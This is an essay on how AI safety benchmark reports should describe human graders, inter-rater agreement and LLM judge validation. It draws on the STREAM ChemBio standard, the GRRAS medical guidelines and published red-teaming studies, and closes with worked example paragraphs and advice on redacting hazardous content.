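The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, has 28 criteria for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, the documents that AI companies publish alongside new models. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum requirements and a full point for meeting the full requirements. Three of the criteria deal with human graders.

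| Criterion | Half credit | Full credit also requires |
|---|---|---|
| Who graded | Specific qualifications, such as a PhD in microbiology, and any institutional affiliation | The number of graders, how the developer recruited them, and any training |
| How they graded | The content of the instructions, and whether grading was blinded | The number of graders per item, and how the developer settled disagreements |
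| How far they agreed | Whether agreement was high | A suitable statistic, such as kappa or alpha, and any disagreements that matter for the conclusion |

Three more criteria for LLM judges cover which model did the grading, how it graded and whether the developer validated it. For half credit on validation, the report must state whether the developer checked the judge against human experts or another automated grader. If the developer used experts, the report must also give their number and qualifications. For full credit, the report must give an agreement statistic and state whether the check covered all the items or only some.

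These requirements would greatly improve most papers in Mei and colleagues' review, but they are weak on agreement. The sentence "agreement was high" earns half a point, and a single coefficient can earn the full point without a confidence interval or the share of items labelled unsafe. A developer who never checked the LLM judge can get full credit for validation by briefly explaining why. This fits STREAM's purpose of scoring how openly a company describes an evaluation. A badly designed evaluation can score well if the report describes it fully.

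STREAM includes sample wording for each criterion. In one sample, three graders score each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. They disagree on 23% of questions, discuss each disagreement for 15 minutes and exclude 7% of responses because they can't reach a consensus. These figures are invented, so nobody should cite 23% as a typical rate of disagreement. Another sample gives an alpha of 0.81 but not whether the graders calculated it before their discussions or after the exclusions. A developer who copied this wording would omit a detail readers need, because discussion and exclusion both raise agreement.

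Evidence on compliance is limited. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) checked the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM. Of 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and seven were met by none. Results also varied by benchmark within a single report. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another.

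All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison can't show whether companies follow the standard. The three assessors helped write STREAM, although they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. Their discussion focuses on gaps such as missing sample questions and incomplete descriptions of how the companies prompted the models, so it offers little evidence about human grading. In October 2025, they still described version 1 as the current version of the standard.

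### What medicine asks for

Medical researchers have had a comparable checklist since 2011, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies, or GRRAS. Its 15 items cover studies of whether doctors or instruments give consistent results. Several go further than STREAM's criteria on human grading:

- how the researchers chose the sample size
- how they sampled the items
- whether graders worked independently
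- how much time passed between repeated ratings
- how uncertain the agreement figure is
- where readers can find detailed results

The GRRAS checklist has no item on how a disputed case gets its final label. Oster, Carney and colleagues needed one because they were preparing biopsies with reference diagnoses. In *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* (2013), they proposed adding it, along with a fuller description of where the cases came from.

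One pathology paper gives a full account of how its labels were made. Three expert pathologists first diagnosed each biopsy separately. They then got their first diagnoses back and discussed any differences at a shared microscope until they agreed. They also recorded whether each case was borderline, how difficult it was and how confident they felt. One of the three had already screened the original slides, so that expert wasn't seeing the cases for the first time. The researchers included extra cases of two diagnoses that pathologists often get wrong, and planned to adjust their results for how common each diagnosis really is. A safety benchmark that adds extra unsafe responses to test its graders should report a similar adjustment for how common unsafe responses really are.

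Some of these details cannot be added afterwards. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies* recommends deciding before a study starts whether it will measure agreement between graders or each grader's agreement with themselves. The second requires the same grader to label items again, and that grader may have left by the time the developer is writing the paper.

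*Smartphone-Based 3D Surface Imaging for Breast Anthropometry, Symmetry Assessment, and Volumetry* scored each study it reviewed on the GRRAS checklist, with up to two points per item and a maximum of 30. According to the review, these totals measure how completely a study was reported, not its risk of bias.

### Why one pooled figure is not enough

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a plan for a review of such research, separates how closely ratings match from how well they distinguish between items. That is a reason to report both percentage agreement and a chance-corrected coefficient, but even together these figures can mislead if they combine several models.

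Suppose two graders recognise each model's style and stop reading the responses. They label 10% of the first model's responses unsafe and 90% of the second's, each choosing which ones at random. Within each model, their kappa is 0. With equal numbers of responses from the two models, their pooled kappa is 0.64, which is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale. The graders agree on which model is worse, but their labels can't be used to tell which of a model's responses are unsafe.

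*Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (Van Doren and Ford, 2025) shows that agreement between graders can vary from model to model. In the study, 17 people rated 2,904 responses from four models without knowing which model wrote each one. Alpha was 0.799 overall, just below Krippendorff's cutoff of 0.8 for reliable data.

| Responses | Alpha |
|---|---|
| All four models | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o | 0.818 |
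| Qwen VL Plus | 0.794 |
| Pixtral 12B | 0.689 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.534 |

By Krippendorff's cutoffs, the ratings of GPT-4o's responses are reliable, those of Qwen's and Pixtral's support only tentative conclusions, and those of Claude's should be discarded. Van Doren and Ford also calculated alpha by prompt type and found almost no difference, with 0.804 for text-only prompts and 0.792 for prompts with text and images. If they had published only that breakdown, agreement would have looked uniformly good.

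The low agreement figures also have different causes. For Claude, more than half the disagreements were about whether a response was a refusal or a harmless reply, which doesn't affect the unsafe rate. For Pixtral, a notable share were about how severe a serious harm was. Developers should report which labels graders confused with each other as well as how often they disagreed.

The follow-up study by Ford and colleagues reports an alpha of 0.280 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, apparently from the same ratings. Treating refusals differently in the calculation could explain the change, but readers would need the individual ratings to check.

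Benchmarks that use an LLM judge should also report its agreement with human graders by category and language. In *IndicSafe*, kappa between the judge and human graders averaged 0.64 across prompt categories and 0.63 across languages. These averages can't show where the judge fails, and the paper's error analysis found that it missed harmful responses in languages with less training data. A total grader count can likewise hide languages with only one grader. *IndicSafe* used 18 graders to check 3,000 responses in 12 languages, so at least six languages had only one grader each, unless some graders worked in more than one language.

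The same paper gives 0.67 as the agreement between human graders in one place and as the weighted kappa between humans and the judge in another. Both may be correct, but a reader could easily confuse them. A benchmark should report whose labels each coefficient compares.

Breaking results down makes each figure less precise, because it comes from fewer items. A sample of 3,000 responses spread evenly over 12 languages and nine categories has only about 28 for each combination of language and category. Developers should publish the number of items beside each figure and avoid dividing the data so finely that the intervals are too wide to be useful.

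### What to report

The table combines the strongest parts of STREAM and GRRAS with the checks from earlier sections. The last column lists what a single-grader design must add.

| Subject | Every benchmark | If one person graded all or most items |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Number, qualifications, recruitment, training, and any stake in the result | Whether the grader wrote the guide or the paper |
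| Graders per item | How many items received one label, two labels and so on | The share of items that nobody else labelled |
| Grading guide | Full text with examples, its version, and the dates of grading | How the grader settled points the guide leaves open |
| Blinding | Whether graders could see model names, each other's labels or automated suggestions | Whether the grader knew which result would favour the paper |
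| Agreement | Percentage agreement and a named chance-corrected coefficient, both from before any discussion or exclusion, with 95% intervals | Agreement on items the grader labelled twice, the time between labels and the direction of changes; a second grader's agreement on a random subset, or a statement that there was no second grader |
| Prevalence | How often each grader used each label | The same, early and late in the work |
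| Breakdown | Agreement and item counts by category, language and model | Repeat labels by category, if there are enough |
| Disputes | How many, who settled them and how, and how many items the developer excluded | How many items the grader marked as doubtful |
| Other possible scores | The result under other rules for disputes | The result with the second grader's labels, or how many labels would have to change to overturn it |
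| LLM judge | False alarms and misses for each model | A warning that these figures measure how well the judge imitates one person |
| Individual labels | A file with anonymous grader codes, or the reason for withholding it | Both rounds of labels |

A developer who has no room for all of this in the main text should keep the agreement figures, the number of disputes and the alternative scores there, because they show directly how much the headline result could change. The rest can go in an appendix.

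### A model paragraph and a weak one

The essentials fit into one paragraph. This example describes an invented benchmark of fraud requests:

> Two fraud investigators, with eight and eleven years' experience, each labelled all 600 responses (200 from each of three models) as safe or unsafe. The developers hired them through a professional association, and neither has worked for a company whose model is in the test. After 20 practice items, they worked alone, without seeing model names, each other's labels or automated labels. They agreed on 540 responses (90%, 95% interval 87% to 92%), calling 54 unsafe and 486 safe. Of the 60 they disagreed on, the first investigator called 36 unsafe and the second called the other 24 unsafe. Cohen's kappa was 0.59 (95% interval 0.49 to 0.68) overall, and 0.42, 0.54 and 0.60 for models X, Y and Z. A third investigator, who couldn't see the earlier labels,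 settled the 60 disputes and called 21 of those responses unsafe. The final unsafe rate is 12.5%. It would be 9% if all disputed responses counted as safe, 10% if they were excluded and 19% if they all counted as unsafe. The appendix contains the grading guide and every label, but omits the text of 14 responses that contain usable scam scripts.

Readers can recalculate the overall kappa from the four counts. They can also see that agreement was lowest for model X and that a stricter rule for disputes would have raised the unsafe rate by half.

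The same study could appear in a paper like this:

> Expert graders labelled 600 responses using a detailed guide. Agreement was high (0.90), and a senior expert settled the remaining disagreements. Overall, 12.5% of responses were unsafe.

Every sentence in the paragraph is true, and a busy reader might find it reassuring. Under STREAM, it would probably get no points for describing the graders or the process, because it omits the graders' specific qualifications and whether they were blinded. It would get half a point for agreement.

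It is unclear which agreement statistic the 0.90 is. If it is percentage agreement, the 12.5% unsafe rate implies that roughly 78% agreement would be expected by chance. Kappa would then be about 0.54, which is much less impressive than 0.90 and close to the true value of 0.59.

The reader can also work out how much the disputes might have affected the score. If two people graded every response, 90% agreement means 60 disputes, but the weak paragraph doesn't say how the senior expert settled them. If the expert called all 60 unsafe, the graders had agreed on only 15 unsafe responses, or 2.5%. If the expert called all 60 safe, counting them as unsafe instead would raise the rate to 22.5%. Other rules for disputes could therefore give a rate between 2.5% and 22.5%. The full paragraph narrows this range to between 9% and 19%.

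Even that calculation assumes that two people graded every response. The graders may instead have overlapped on 40 responses and divided up the other 560, since "graders labelled 600 responses" fits either design. The reader also can't tell whether the senior expert saw the earlier labels, whether any grader worked for the developer, or which model had the most disputed responses.

A detailed paragraph can still contain mistakes. Mei and colleagues recommend a short summary of this kind and offer one about their own review as a template. The template gives 73% agreement and a kappa of 0.54 on yes-or-no questions, but their methods section gives 81% and 0.51. For multiple-choice questions, the template gives kappas of 0.25 to 0.3, and the methods section gives 0.52 and 0.46. Readers would need the underlying labels to find out which figures are right, which is a good reason to release the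 labels.

### Hazardous content and graders' privacy

Developers may have legitimate concerns about publishing a few rows of the table. Sample responses about nerve agents could help someone make one, and a description such as "a toxicologist from a particular institute" may identify a grader who would rather stay anonymous. Developers can still publish the number of disputes, a kappa with its interval and the score under another rule, which contain no information about chemistry and rarely any about a person.

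STREAM allows developers to black out the dangerous parts of an example. Its invented sample hides the pathogen, the genetic change and the laboratory steps, but still shows the kind of task and how difficult the question was compared with the rest of the test. Developers can likewise publish the rules of a grading guide and replace its dangerous examples with descriptions.

If publishing even a redacted version would be risky, the developer can give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from it. Readers then have to trust that body, so the statement should specify what the body examined. For example, "we read the full guide and recalculated agreement from the original labels" is much more useful than "we reviewed the evaluation".

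Publishing individual labels requires more care than publishing totals, because if the responses are already public, a file of severity scores could help a malicious reader find the most dangerous ones. The developer could release the labels with item numbers and broad categories but without the responses. Anyone could still recalculate agreement and test other rules for settling disputes.

STREAM asks for graders' qualifications and any institutional affiliation, but lets developers leave out information that is likely to identify individual graders. In a small field, "PhD in organophosphate chemistry, university employee" may be as much as a developer can safely publish. Replacing names with codes may not be enough if the file also lists each grader's age, ethnicity and disability, because colleagues could recognise the combination. The developer can publish the labels and the demographic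 summary separately, or give the file that links them only to researchers who agree to keep it confidential. The developer should tell graders which it plans to do before they start, since some may agree to grade only if their individual labels stay private.

Privacy is hardest to protect when there is only one grader, because anyone who knows who did the work can attribute every label to that person, even if a code replaces their name. The developer can still publish the grader's field, years of experience, any stake in the result and agreement with their own earlier labels. If the developer has to withhold some of these details, it should withhold the stake last, because without it readers can't tell an outside expert from an author grading their own benchmark.
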